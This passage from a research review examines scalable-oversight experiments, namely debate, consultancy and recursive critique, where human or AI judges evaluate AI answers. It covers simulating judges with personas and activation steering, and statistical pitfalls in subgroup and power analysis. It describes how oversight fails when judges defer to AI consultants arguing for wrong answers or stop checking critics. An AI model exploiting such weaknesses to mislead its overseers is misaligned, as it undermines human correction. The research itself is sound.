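This experiment also measured reasoning skills. People who were better with numbers were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), as were people who were better at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises (0.15). Neither a logic puzzle nor a test of the tendency to accept intuitive but wrong answers predicted accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether any of these skills changed how much the two arguments helped. The arguments might help most when a person tends to defer to the AI, since they give her a reason to doubt it. But each person answered only four questions, so it would be difficult to tell who tends to defer.

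### Judging critiques written by other people

Wen and colleagues tested recursive critique on 32 graduates in China, of whom 22 had studied STEM subjects and ten had studied liberal arts. Most had worked full-time labelling data. They answered exam questions from scratch, judged pairs of other participants' answers, or judged pairs of critiques. Each of the five exam subjects had 64 questions, and participants had up to 20 minutes for each question.

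People answered school mathematics questions correctly 66.3% of the time when they worked from scratch. Accuracy rose to 82.5% for first-order critiques, 90.6% for second-order critiques and 93.8% for third-order critiques. Critics at the higher levels also had more material, so part of the improvement could have come from collecting more opinions.

The researchers therefore compared critiques with votes that took about the same effort. By their count, one second-order critique takes as much effort as a majority vote among five independent answers, or as a vote among three critiques of the same two answers.

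| Subject | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | One second-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

In mathematics, a second-order critique gains 24 points over a single answer, and voting alone accounts for about 15 of them. Averaged over the five subjects, the second-order critique beats a vote among answers by 4.5 points, but it beats a vote among first-order critiques by only 1.6, or about one question in each set of 64. These results are reasonable evidence that critiques help people, but little evidence that critiques of critiques help them more.

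The evidence for the third level is no more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested it in only two subjects, and it gained three points in mathematics, or two questions out of 64, and four questions in English reading. An equal-effort vote among second-order critiques came within two questions of the third level in mathematics and three in English.

Wen and colleagues also cite time and confidence as evidence that judging gets easier at higher levels. People took almost 18 minutes on average to answer a Chinese reading question, and about ten to judge critiques of the answers. Higher-level judges need less time despite having more to read, which matters if evaluators are expensive. Confidence also generally rose with the level, but the direct-review results are a good reason not to treat that as a sign of accuracy.

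### Judging critiques written by AI

Wen and colleagues ran a second set of tests on harder mathematics and English questions, which the AI models answered more accurately than the participants did. Two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and all the critiques except the last, and a person judged the final pair of texts.

| Test | Person alone | First-order critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
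|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did worse at the third level than at the second in three of the four tests and better in the fourth. Across all four tests, they were right on 159 of 256 judgements at the first level, 165 at the second and 164 at the third. Almost all the benefit came from comparing two AI answers, and going further made practically no difference.

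Even the benefit at the first level came partly from people deferring to the AI. The AI's answers were right 57% of the time on average, and people judging them were right 62% of the time, a gain of about five points. People also added about five points when they judged AI critiques. At the third level, the AI critiques were already right 62% of the time and the human judges were right 64% of the time, so a person who copied one of the AI's verdicts at random would have done nearly as well.

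The tests excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This made them more informative about choosing between conflicting answers, but it removed the questions on which an AI system consistently makes the same mistake. In recursive critique, unlike in debate, there may be no one arguing against such a mistake. Two smaller language models were tested as critics. When both answers they were shown were wrong, one model found the right answer 14% of the time and the other 1%. People may do better, but these tests don't show whether they would.

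### Background, and the missing comparison with debate

Wen and colleagues give no results by academic background in the paper or its appendix, so we don't know whether the liberal arts graduates gained more from mathematical critiques than the STEM graduates did. They might have gained more because a critique picks out the disputed step and saves them from solving the whole problem, or less if they couldn't tell which critic was right about that step. The experiment was too small to settle this. If participants shared the work evenly, the ten liberal arts graduates made about 20 of the 64 third-order judgements in mathematics, so a single answer would change their score by about five percentage points.

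The differences between subjects offer a little evidence about how the evaluator's skill matters. When people judged each other's work, they gained least from second-order critiques in English reading, where they started out weakest. In the tests with AI texts, evaluators started out even weaker in English but gained much more. This is likely because critics who are as weak as the evaluator can't supply much that she lacks, whereas an AI system that is better at English can. But these are comparisons between tasks, so they can't show that a weak reader would gain more than a strong one from the same critiques. The same question remains open for expert reviewers who use AI critiques of code.

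No known experiment compares recursive critique with debate for the same human judges. Even the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had no critique condition. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

The closest comparison uses language models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts on coding and logic problems in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement.

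The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where it did not help, the judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of testing it, and it checked the solution less often than it had without a critic. If people behave the same way, a single critique should suit someone with the knowledge and patience to check the alleged flaw against the answer. Someone who can't do that can only trust or ignore the critique, and a second critic who disagrees with the first won't necessarily make that choice easier.

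## Can language models stand in for different kinds of human evaluator?

Experiments on how well protocols suit different people have been small, partly because the right people are hard to find. Rahman and colleagues spent about $2,000 on a survey to find their 68 judges, before paying for any judgements. Language models can judge the same debates cheaply and as often as a researcher likes. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI judges.

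Simulation also lets researchers assign beliefs at random, which they can't do with people. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed probably also differs from someone who remembers Concorde in age, education and interest in aircraft. A researcher can show a model the same debate twice, giving it a true belief the first time and a false one the second, so that only the belief changes. If the model behaved like a person with that belief, developers could try many protocols on simulated novices or skeptics and recruit people to test only the most promising ones.

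### Giving a model a belief

The simplest method is a persona prompt, which tells the model who it is supposed to be. Rahman and colleagues built one for each human judge from the judge's survey answers. Each prompt gave GPT-4o the judge's age, gender, education, politics and religion, followed by their answers to 13 yes-or-no questions, such as whether masks protect against COVID-19.

Carro and colleagues mostly put only a belief, without a biography, in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They might tell a judge that humans have never built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and instruct it to respond "authentically from this perspective".

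With three small open models, they also tried changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They recorded these numbers while the model answered science questions in character, for example as a physicist or as someone with a lifelong fear of flying. Subtracting the average for its ordinary answers gave a direction v for that character. While the model judged, they adjusted its activations h in eight layers:

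h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations already point in the character's direction. If it is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise nothing changes.

This steering was the weakest of the methods. With steering alone, the models' first answers matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for a belief in the system prompt and 79% for steering, belief and a demographic persona together. Steering also reduced Gemma-3-4B's accuracy, from 72% with no belief induced to 62% when it was steered towards characters who were supposed to know the truth. The characters meant to hold false beliefs included a peace activist, a pessimistic artist and several religious people, a choice that seems based more on stereotype than on evidence about who believes what.

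### More accurate than the people they imitated

After debate, GPT-4o with a persona judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims correctly when the debaters knew the persona and could tailor their arguments to it, and 77.3% when they didn't know it, as in the human experiment. Human judges scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%.

Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that persona judges could supervise advanced AI systems. But a good stand-in for a person should make that person's mistakes, so scoring seven or eight points higher counts against the simulation. It is also odd that taking on the views of people who were right 70% of the time made GPT-4o more accurate. Other differences between the prompts may explain the gain. In the consultancy versions, for example, only the persona prompt includes rules about what counts as verified evidence.

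A better test is whether each simulated judge gives the same verdict as the person it imitates. Rahman and colleagues reran the human sessions with AI judges and counted how often their verdicts matched those of the human judges.

| Agreement with the human judge | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Debate, skeptical | 70.4% | 64.8% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 53.7% | 67.4% |
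| Consultancy, skeptical | 50.7% | 62.0% |

With a persona, agreement was between 62% and 67%. The researchers compared these rates with 50%, but two judges who are usually right will agree more often than that even if they have nothing else in common. If their mistakes are independent and they are right with frequencies a and b, they agree with frequency

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The formula gives 61% for a person who is right 70.1% of the time and a persona judge who is right 77.3% of the time. Actual agreement after debate was 66.1% across both groups, only about five points higher. Without a persona, the formula gives 58% and actual agreement was 67.9%, about ten points higher. The persona therefore doesn't seem to have made GPT-4o better at predicting an individual's verdict after a debate, and may have made it worse. Even the agreement above the formula's figures may only mean that people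 and models find the same claims easy.

In consultancy, personas did raise agreement, by 12.5 points overall. This is the best evidence that they capture something about the people they represent. But the persona judges' task was much easier because the researchers had chosen claims that closely resembled the survey questions. For example, a persona could include someone's opinion of hydroxychloroquine when the claim was also about hydroxychloroquine.

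The published accuracy comparison pools mainstream and skeptical personas, so it can't show whether debate helped simulated mainstream judges more than simulated skeptics, the pattern that the human averages suggested.

### Judges with an induced false belief

Carro and colleagues report results by belief, and their simulated judges behaved differently from people. People with false beliefs became more accurate after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief in its system prompt, became less accurate. Of the other models given false beliefs in the same way, some became more accurate and some less.

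| Judge with a false belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Like the human rise, Claude's fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.13 without correction). It is probably real, though, because Claude fell again, from 14.6% to 5.6%, when the question after the debate was a different one on the same topic (p = 0.032). The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the fall for GPT-5.2 are both statistically significant (p < 0.001 before correction). A researcher who simulated people with false beliefs would therefore conclude that debate helps or harms them depending on which company's model she used.

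The instructions may be part of the problem. They required the judge to respond from its assigned perspective throughout and ignore its general knowledge, but also to revise its belief if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret these instructions as conflicting, in which case some of the results show how a model resolves the conflict rather than how it weighs evidence.

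The final prompts also differ between protocols. As printed, the debate prompt includes the judge's first answer and an instruction to take it into account, while the consultancy prompt refers only to the belief in the system prompt. This reminder may make judges in debate more likely to stick to their first answer, which would make debate look worse than consultancy for judges who start out wrong.

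Even with better prompts, the models would still have too much knowledge from training. With no belief induced, the AI judges answered about 80% of the questions correctly before any debate, compared with 48% for people. A model prompted with a false belief has usually still been trained on the correct fact. When a debater mentions Concorde, the model may retrieve that fact, which then conflicts with the instruction to hold the false belief, whereas a person who has never heard of Concorde faces no such conflict.

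Induced beliefs are also more consistent than real ones. The main AI judges' first answers matched their assigned belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. In the model of belief updating, a judge who starts further from the truth needs stronger evidence to change her answer, so simulated believers should be harder to correct. The starting point can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest starting accuracy and gained the most. Still, researchers could weaken the induced belief until the model's first answers matched people's before comparing protocols.

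The models also differed from people in confidence. People became more confident after a debate, from 58 to 68 on average. The five commercial models became less confident when their system prompt gave them a belief, even where their accuracy rose. Qwen, one of the small open models, grew more confident in its false answers. With false beliefs, the commercial models were less confident when right than when wrong. People's confidence helped show which verdicts to trust, but a trial with these simulated judges would have suggested discarding the correct verdicts.

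### What AI judges show about ability

Models also differ greatly in skill, so researchers can use them to study how able a judge has to be. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did this with questions about texts, images, mathematics, coding and logic. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little benefit over answering alone, and it could make judges perform worse if they were too weak or too similar to the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. If so, a model's low score might not mean that a person of similar ability would also struggle.

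The later experiments by Carro and colleagues support the same conclusion. With no belief induced, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, perhaps because it is too close in ability to the debaters to learn much from them, though the drop could be due to chance. Accuracy also fell for three small open models. Weakness does not seem to explain their losses, because they started at between 68% and 74%, well above people, who gained 16 points.

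The small models' results also depended on which argument they read first. When Gemma started with a true belief, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 94.8% if it read the case for the truth first, but fell to 29.3% if it read the false case first. Llama and Qwen showed smaller versions of the same effect, and Claude showed none. Small models are therefore poor stand-ins for human novices, who may know nothing about the subject but can still keep two arguments in mind.

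In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for a more specific kind of ability. They compared debate between a proposer and a critic with open consultancy, using five pairs of models, each with a debater that was better at the task than the judge.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved by judge alone | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
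| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The last column is in points of macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of accepted solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

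The code results fit the capability threshold in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers, since only the strongest of the three judges gained. But three judges are too few to show where any threshold lies. Across both tasks, the critic's advantage over the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones predicts whether the judge gains, while the judge's success at solving problems alone does not. That advantage was close to zero in the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit.

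Those two judges also mostly stopped checking the problem themselves when there was a critic. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The judges that benefited kept checking at least 91% of the time. Better critics and judges that kept checking always occurred together in these five pairs, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone.

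The critic also helped judges with opposite biases. Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash tended to accept wrong solutions when they saw only the solution, and they improved mainly by rejecting more of them. Opus 4.5 was too ready to reject correct solutions and improved mainly by accepting more. If people are similar, a critic could help both trusting and suspicious reviewers.

To test whether these results hold for people, researchers could measure how well each person and the AI critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones. They could then see whether critiques mainly help people who are worse at this than the critic but still check its claims. The size of any effect would be harder to carry over from models to people, because the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when Qwen3.5-35B received a simpler prompt.

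### Matching the interaction

Researchers often check a simulation by comparing its average results with people's. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 looks like a reasonable stand-in for the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

| Final accuracy (differences are our calculations) | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, after consultancy | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| All judges, after debate | 57.6% | 50.8% |
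| Advantage of debate, true belief | +11.9 points | +18.4 points |
| Advantage of debate, false belief | +10.1 points | −12.9 points |
| Difference between the two advantages | 1.8 points | 31.4 points |

The averages differ by less than a point after consultancy and by about seven points after debate. But in Claude's results, unlike the human results, which protocol gives higher accuracy depends on whether the initial belief is true. After consultancy, Claude's accuracy moved towards 50% with either belief, and Carro and colleagues think it was deferring to whoever was arguing. After debate, Claude moved further towards the belief it had been given. An organisation that followed the simulation would use debate for people with true beliefs and consultancy for people with false ones. If the human averages are right, the people with false beliefs would be about ten points less accurate after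 consultancy than after debate.

A simulation meant to show which protocol suits whom therefore has to reproduce the last row of the table. It should approximate the difference between groups. At minimum, the protocol that works better for each simulated group should also work better for the corresponding human group.

Neither set of simulated judges has passed this test. Rahman and colleagues' comparison pools the belief groups, so it can't be used for the test. Carro and colleagues ran consultancy only with Claude, so their other models can't be tested either. Claude probably fails, but this isn't certain. Its interaction differs from the human one by 30 points, a little less than twice the standard error of that difference. The standard error is about five points for Claude's interaction, if we treat its judgements as independent, and 15 for the human one.

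Most of the uncertainty comes from the human data, so more simulations won't resolve it. Researchers would first need a human experiment large enough to measure the interaction well in at least one subject. If a simulation matched that result, and then matched people in a second subject with its prompts unchanged, researchers could reasonably use it to screen protocols in a third.

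## How can a real subgroup difference be told from an artefact?

A small experiment can show a difference between two kinds of evaluator where none exists, or miss a real one. Medical researchers know this problem well. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in which 14% to 26% of clinical trials and meta-analyses (studies that pool trials) emphasised at least one subgroup difference, and adds that many such claims later proved spurious. Oversight experiments are open to the same mistakes, and to another that arises from how often the AI is right. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless the example names a study.

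### Significant in one group only

A significant result among novices and a non-significant one among experts do not show that a protocol helps only novices. Suppose debate beats direct review by 14 points among novices (p = 0.005) and by 6.5 points among experts (p = 0.19), each with a standard error of 5 points. The two advantages differ by 7.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. If debate helped both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly 30% of the time.

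Gelman and Stern (2006) make this point in their title, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Gelman makes a similar argument in a 2016 blog post, *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, by comparing p-values of 0.005 and 0.2.

Researchers can check whether a subgroup difference is real by testing the difference itself and reporting its confidence interval. In *Confirmation bias*, the AI-written guidelines had a significant effect in the first wave of freelancers but not in the second, yet the difference between the waves could easily be due to chance.

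### Percentage points and odds

Novices go from 55% to 65% correct when they get a debate, and experts go from 90% to 95%. Novices gain more in percentage points (ten against five), but experts gain more in odds. The novices' odds of a right answer rise from 1.22 to 1.86, a ratio of 1.5, while the experts' rise from 9 to 19, a ratio of 2.1. Debate also removes a larger share of the experts' errors, half compared with about a fifth for novices.

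A table of percentages and a regression on odds can show opposite interactions in the same data, and both can be correct. Experts who start at 90% also have only ten percentage points left to gain. If a debate multiplied everyone's odds by 1.5, novices would rise from 55% to 65%, but experts only from 90% to 93%. In the model of belief updating, evidence of a fixed strength multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. We should therefore expect novices to gain more percentage points even when both groups use the evidence equally well.

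Schandelmaier and colleagues accept any scale, so researchers have to choose one that suits their purpose. An organisation that wants to know how many extra correct verdicts it will get for its reviewers' time should measure the difference in percentage points. A psychologist who wants to know whether experts make better use of an argument should compare odds or sensitivity. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, and publish all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the result on another scale.

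### People sorted by their first answer

Grouping people by whether their first answer was right can create a false subgroup difference through regression to the mean. If a hundred people guess between two answers, read something useless, and guess again, about 50 will be wrong the first time, and about 25 of those will be right the second time. Accuracy rises from 0% to about 50% in the group that was wrong at first, and falls from 100% to about 50% in the group that was right. Although nobody learned anything, a chart of the two groups would seem to show a protocol that corrects mistaken people and misleads well-informed ones.

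Some real judges guess and others believe their answer, which makes the effect smaller and harder to spot. If 40% of the people who began wrong were guessing and the rest firmly believed the false answer, the group's accuracy would still rise from 0% to 20% even with a useless protocol.

One way to avoid this bias is to sort people by a separate measure, as Carro and colleagues did with general beliefs. This works on average, but one condition can still have an unlucky set of first guesses, such as the low starting score of the judges with false beliefs who went on to read a debate.

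Researchers can also compare two protocols among people who gave the same first answer. Those who guessed will drift back towards 50% accuracy under both protocols, so the drift cancels out, provided guessing is equally common in both. One such comparison found that debate was better than consultancy at keeping people right, but no better at correcting those who were wrong. A third option is to measure the drift directly, using a control group whose members answer twice with nothing in between. Neither of the two experiments on prior belief had such a group.

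### How often the AI is right

The next table compares a judge who always agrees with the AI consultant and a judge who makes up her own mind.

| Accuracy (invented) | Assigned consultancy | Consultant right 90% of the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Judges independently | 65% | 65% | 70% |

The independent judge scores 15 points higher than the judge who always agrees in assigned consultancy, but 25 points lower with the reliable consultant. Debate's advantage over consultancy can also depend on which consultancy is used. For the independent judge, the advantage is five points in both cases. The judge who always agrees scores 10 points higher with debate than in assigned consultancy, but 30 points lower with debate than with the reliable consultant. Comparing debate with assigned consultancy therefore gives an interaction in which both judges should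 have debate, while comparing it with the reliable consultant gives a crossover. The judges are the same in both comparisons, and the researcher created the crossover by choosing how often the consultant would be right.

Researchers should report each group's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, so that readers can weight the two figures to match how often their own AI system is right. Researchers should also state what a person who always agreed with the AI would have scored.

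Recchia and colleagues point out that assigned consultancy gives equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers, so an experiment can measure both equally well. They gave up that balance in their main experiment, where the AI was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, because they wanted to study a bias that assigned consultancy can't capture. People who know that an AI is usually right may trust it more on every question, including the ones it gets wrong. Weighting the results from a consultant that is right 50% of the time to imitate one that is right 90% of the time misses that extra trust. It would be safer to run the experiment at two accuracy rates and tell the judges which one applies.

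### People in the wrong group

Suppose debate adds 12 points for real novices and two for real experts, a difference of ten. A questionnaire sorts people into two groups of equal size, but a quarter of the people in each belong in the other. The group labelled "novices" then gains 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5 points, and the group labelled "experts" gains 4.5. The observed difference is five points, half the true one. If a share m of each group is in the wrong place,

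observed difference = (1 − 2m) × true difference

and at m = 0.5 the difference disappears. As long as the sorting errors have nothing to do with how people respond to the protocols, they hide real interactions and don't create false ones. A null result based on crude labels is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of evaluator respond alike.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges' general belief matched their first specific answer 67% of the time. If the belief that matters is the one about the question under debate, grouping judges by general belief put about a third of them in the wrong group and would show only about a third of any difference. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 39 points larger for judges whose first answer was right than for those whose first answer was wrong. Between the two belief groups, that difference would shrink to about 13 points, which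 is less than the standard error of the comparison. The large difference by first answer is therefore compatible with the lack of a clear difference by general belief.

Rahman and colleagues recruited people with clear views on COVID-19, which reduced errors in sorting them into groups. The results may therefore not apply to the many people whose views are mixed.

Researchers also lose information when they cut a scale into groups, because they discard the variation within each group. A cut at 50 separates a judge with a confidence of 49 from one with 51, though the two are nearly identical. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a systematic review of how medical researchers handle subgroups, advises analysing such traits on their natural scale. Cutting them makes interactions harder to detect and can bias the result, depending on where the cut falls.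 For oversight, this would mean using the score on a test of subject knowledge instead of a label such as "expert".

If researchers measure the trait well in a sample of the judges, they can estimate m and divide the observed difference by 1 − 2m. This gives a better estimate of the difference's size, but the standard error grows by the same factor, so the evidence that a difference exists is no stronger.

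### Judges and questions

If five lawyers and five non-lawyers each judge 40 debates and 40 direct reviews, the study has 800 sessions but only ten people. All 40 of one lawyer's debates will raise the lawyers' average if she is superb at judging debates, and her talent will look like an effect of legal training in an analysis that treats the sessions as independent.

Using too few questions causes the same problem. Suppose 500 lawyers and 500 non-lawyers all judge the same four questions, and the outcome of one debate depends on a phrase only lawyers understand. That phrase makes debate look better for lawyers in a quarter of the debates, however many people take part.

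Judges and questions are therefore two separate sources of random variation. If J judges in each group work through the same Q questions, and each question appears under both protocols, the standard error of the interaction is roughly

SE² ≈ 2σ_J² / J + σ_Q² / Q + noise

Here σ_J is how much the protocol advantage varies between judges of the same kind, and σ_Q is how much the difference between the groups' advantages varies from question to question. The noise shrinks as the number of sessions grows. Questions that are hard for everyone don't matter, because their difficulty cancels out. But if σ_Q is 20 points and there are four questions, the standard error can't fall below ten points, however many judges there are.

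Recchia and colleagues estimated that performance, measured in log-odds, had a standard deviation of 0.29 between judges and 0.85 between questions. If a typical judge assigns a probability of 50% to the right answer on a typical question, a judge one standard deviation better would assign 57%, and the typical judge would assign 70% on a question one standard deviation easier. These figures describe general performance, not the advantage of one protocol over another, but they suggest that researchers should worry at least as much about having too few questions as about having too few judges.

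The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each judge and each question its own adjustment. To test an interaction, the model should also let the protocol's advantage vary across judges and questions. The regression by Rahman and colleagues adjusts for each judge but not for each claim, although their 896 sessions used at most 121 claims. If debate helped one belief group more on some claims than on others, the published interval understates the uncertainty about the interaction.

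A simpler method, which needs no statistical model, is to calculate one protocol advantage for each judge, then shuffle the labels "expert" and "novice" among the judges thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Carro and colleagues used a similar test for group discussions, where people in the same room influence each other. They calculated the net change in correct answers for each room and randomly flipped the signs of those changes, so that each room counted as one unit however many people were in it.

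### Many traits and one result

If a researcher tests ten traits that make no difference, each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. She may have tested age, education, numeracy, trust in AI and others, but a reader who sees only the significant trait can't know how many she tested. Schandelmaier and colleagues call chance the fundamental reason for misleading subgroup claims. The significant trait's effect will usually be exaggerated too, because chance helped make it significant.

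Researchers can prevent this by naming the trait, the expected direction and the measure in a public plan before they collect data. Recchia and colleagues registered three hypotheses about their guidelines and labelled later analyses, including the comparison of waves, as exploratory.

When there are good reasons to test several traits, the p-values need correcting. The Holm method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After this correction, the improvement that Carro and colleagues found among judges with false beliefs was no longer significant. By our calculation, the correction multiplied that p-value by 22.

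No correction accounts for unreported tests or for analysis choices based on the data. Rahman and colleagues fitted separate regressions for consultancy and debate, and chose what to adjust for partly by stepwise selection, a procedure that picks the variables that fit best. The consultancy regression adjusts for politics, while the debate regression adjusts for whether people live in a city, a suburb or the countryside, so the effects of belief in the two are not strictly comparable. This difference in adjustment seems to have mattered little, because the ratio between the effects (1.10 to 0.70, or about 1.57) is almost the same as the 1.55 from the combined regression, which makes the same adjustment for both protocols.

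### People removed after the protocol began

Suppose debate and direct review work equally well, with careful people scoring 70% with either and careless people 50%. A fifth of the novices and none of the experts are careless. An attention check excludes every careless novice after a long debate but none after a short direct review. The remaining novices then score 70% with debate and 66% with direct review, while experts score 70% with both. Debate appears to suit novices better only because the check removed the careless ones from the debate group.

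Carro and colleagues gave their attention check after the debate or consultancy and based it on a detail of the subject discussed, so passing could depend on which protocol a person had just been through. About a quarter of the people they recruited do not appear in the results, and their absence could account for a difference of several points. Rahman and colleagues selected people more directly, choosing the debate judges for their good work in the consultancies.

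It is better to screen people before assigning them to a protocol. Recchia and colleagues recruited only freelancers who had already completed a miniature version of the task, and lost just three of the first 70. Researchers should then analyse everyone they assigned, including those who turned out to be careless, which medical researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis. This gives a more realistic answer, because an organisation that adopts a protocol will have some careless reviewers. If researchers have to exclude some people, the paper should report how many they excluded from each group under each protocol.

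It also matters when the trait is measured. Someone who has just watched one AI system expose another's false claim may report less trust in AI than she would have beforehand. If researchers group people by that answer, the protocol has affected who is in which group. Schandelmaier and colleagues warn that their criteria may not apply to traits measured after people have been assigned to a treatment.

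### Criteria for believing a subgroup claim

Those criteria form an instrument called ICEMAN. Schandelmaier and colleagues found 36 candidate criteria in the medical literature, reduced them with a panel of 15 experts, and tested the result on 17 potential users. For a single randomised trial, ICEMAN has five core questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
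- Did earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers test only a few traits, or allow for the number they tested?
- If the trait is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut points?

Each answer raises or lowers the claim's credibility. The user then gives an overall rating from very low (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). The question about the p-value counts no more than the others, so a claim with a borderline p-value can be fairly credible if researchers predicted it and earlier evidence agrees, and a claim that rests only on a tiny p-value can have low credibility. An older list by Sun and colleagues has ten questions and no final score, according to *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, which used it to assess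 claims about a lung treatment.

The next table applies ICEMAN to three findings on prior belief. The first two are differences between belief groups, and the third is the pattern that appears when we sort judges by their first answer.

| Our answers | Debate's advantage is larger for mainstream judges (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate's advantage is larger for judges with false beliefs (Carro and colleagues) | Debate's advantage is larger for judges whose first answer was right (both studies) |
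|---|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted | None stated | None stated | No, found afterwards |
| Earlier evidence | None | Points the other way | Each study supports the other |
| Interaction test | p = 0.13 | p ≈ 0.35 for gains, 0.9 for final accuracy | p ≈ 0.01 or less in each |
| Few traits tested | Probably yes | Probably yes | Unclear |
| No arbitrary cut points | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credibility | Very low to low | Very low | Low to moderate |

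These ratings are generous because ICEMAN assumes random assignment to treatments, which neither study clearly used. Its core questions also do not cover how often the AI was right or who dropped out.

A rating of very low doesn't mean the two belief groups respond alike. Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN only for claims that a difference exists, and say that claims of no difference would need other criteria. The difference by first answer is the most believable of the three, but it can't rate much higher until somebody predicts it and then finds it in new data. Medicine offers little guidance on how likely it is to replicate, because attempts to replicate subgroup findings from clinical trials are extremely rare.

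## How large must an experiment be, and how should it be laid out?

The experiments on prior belief were too small to distinguish a useful difference between groups from chance, and no change in the analysis can fix that. Researchers normally plan an experiment to have a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference, and *80% power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when there is a difference of a chosen size. The number of people needed then depends on the smallest difference they want to detect.

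### One judgement per person

Count a right judgement as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If accuracy is near 60%, the variance of a single judgement is σ² = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose N people judge one question each, half of them after a debate and half by direct review. The standard error of debate's advantage is

SE = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that mark, the true advantage has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. Setting the true advantage δ equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

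N = 4 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 7.5/δ²

An advantage of 10 points (δ = 0.10) therefore takes about 750 people.

To test whether the advantage differs between experts and novices, we split the same people into four cells of N/4. The interaction is one difference minus another, so it collects the noise of all four cells:

SE = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

N = 16 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 30/δ²

| Size of the difference | People needed to find a protocol advantage | People needed to find an interaction |
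|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 190 | 750 |
| 10 points | 750 | 3,000 |
| 5 points | 3,000 | 12,000 |

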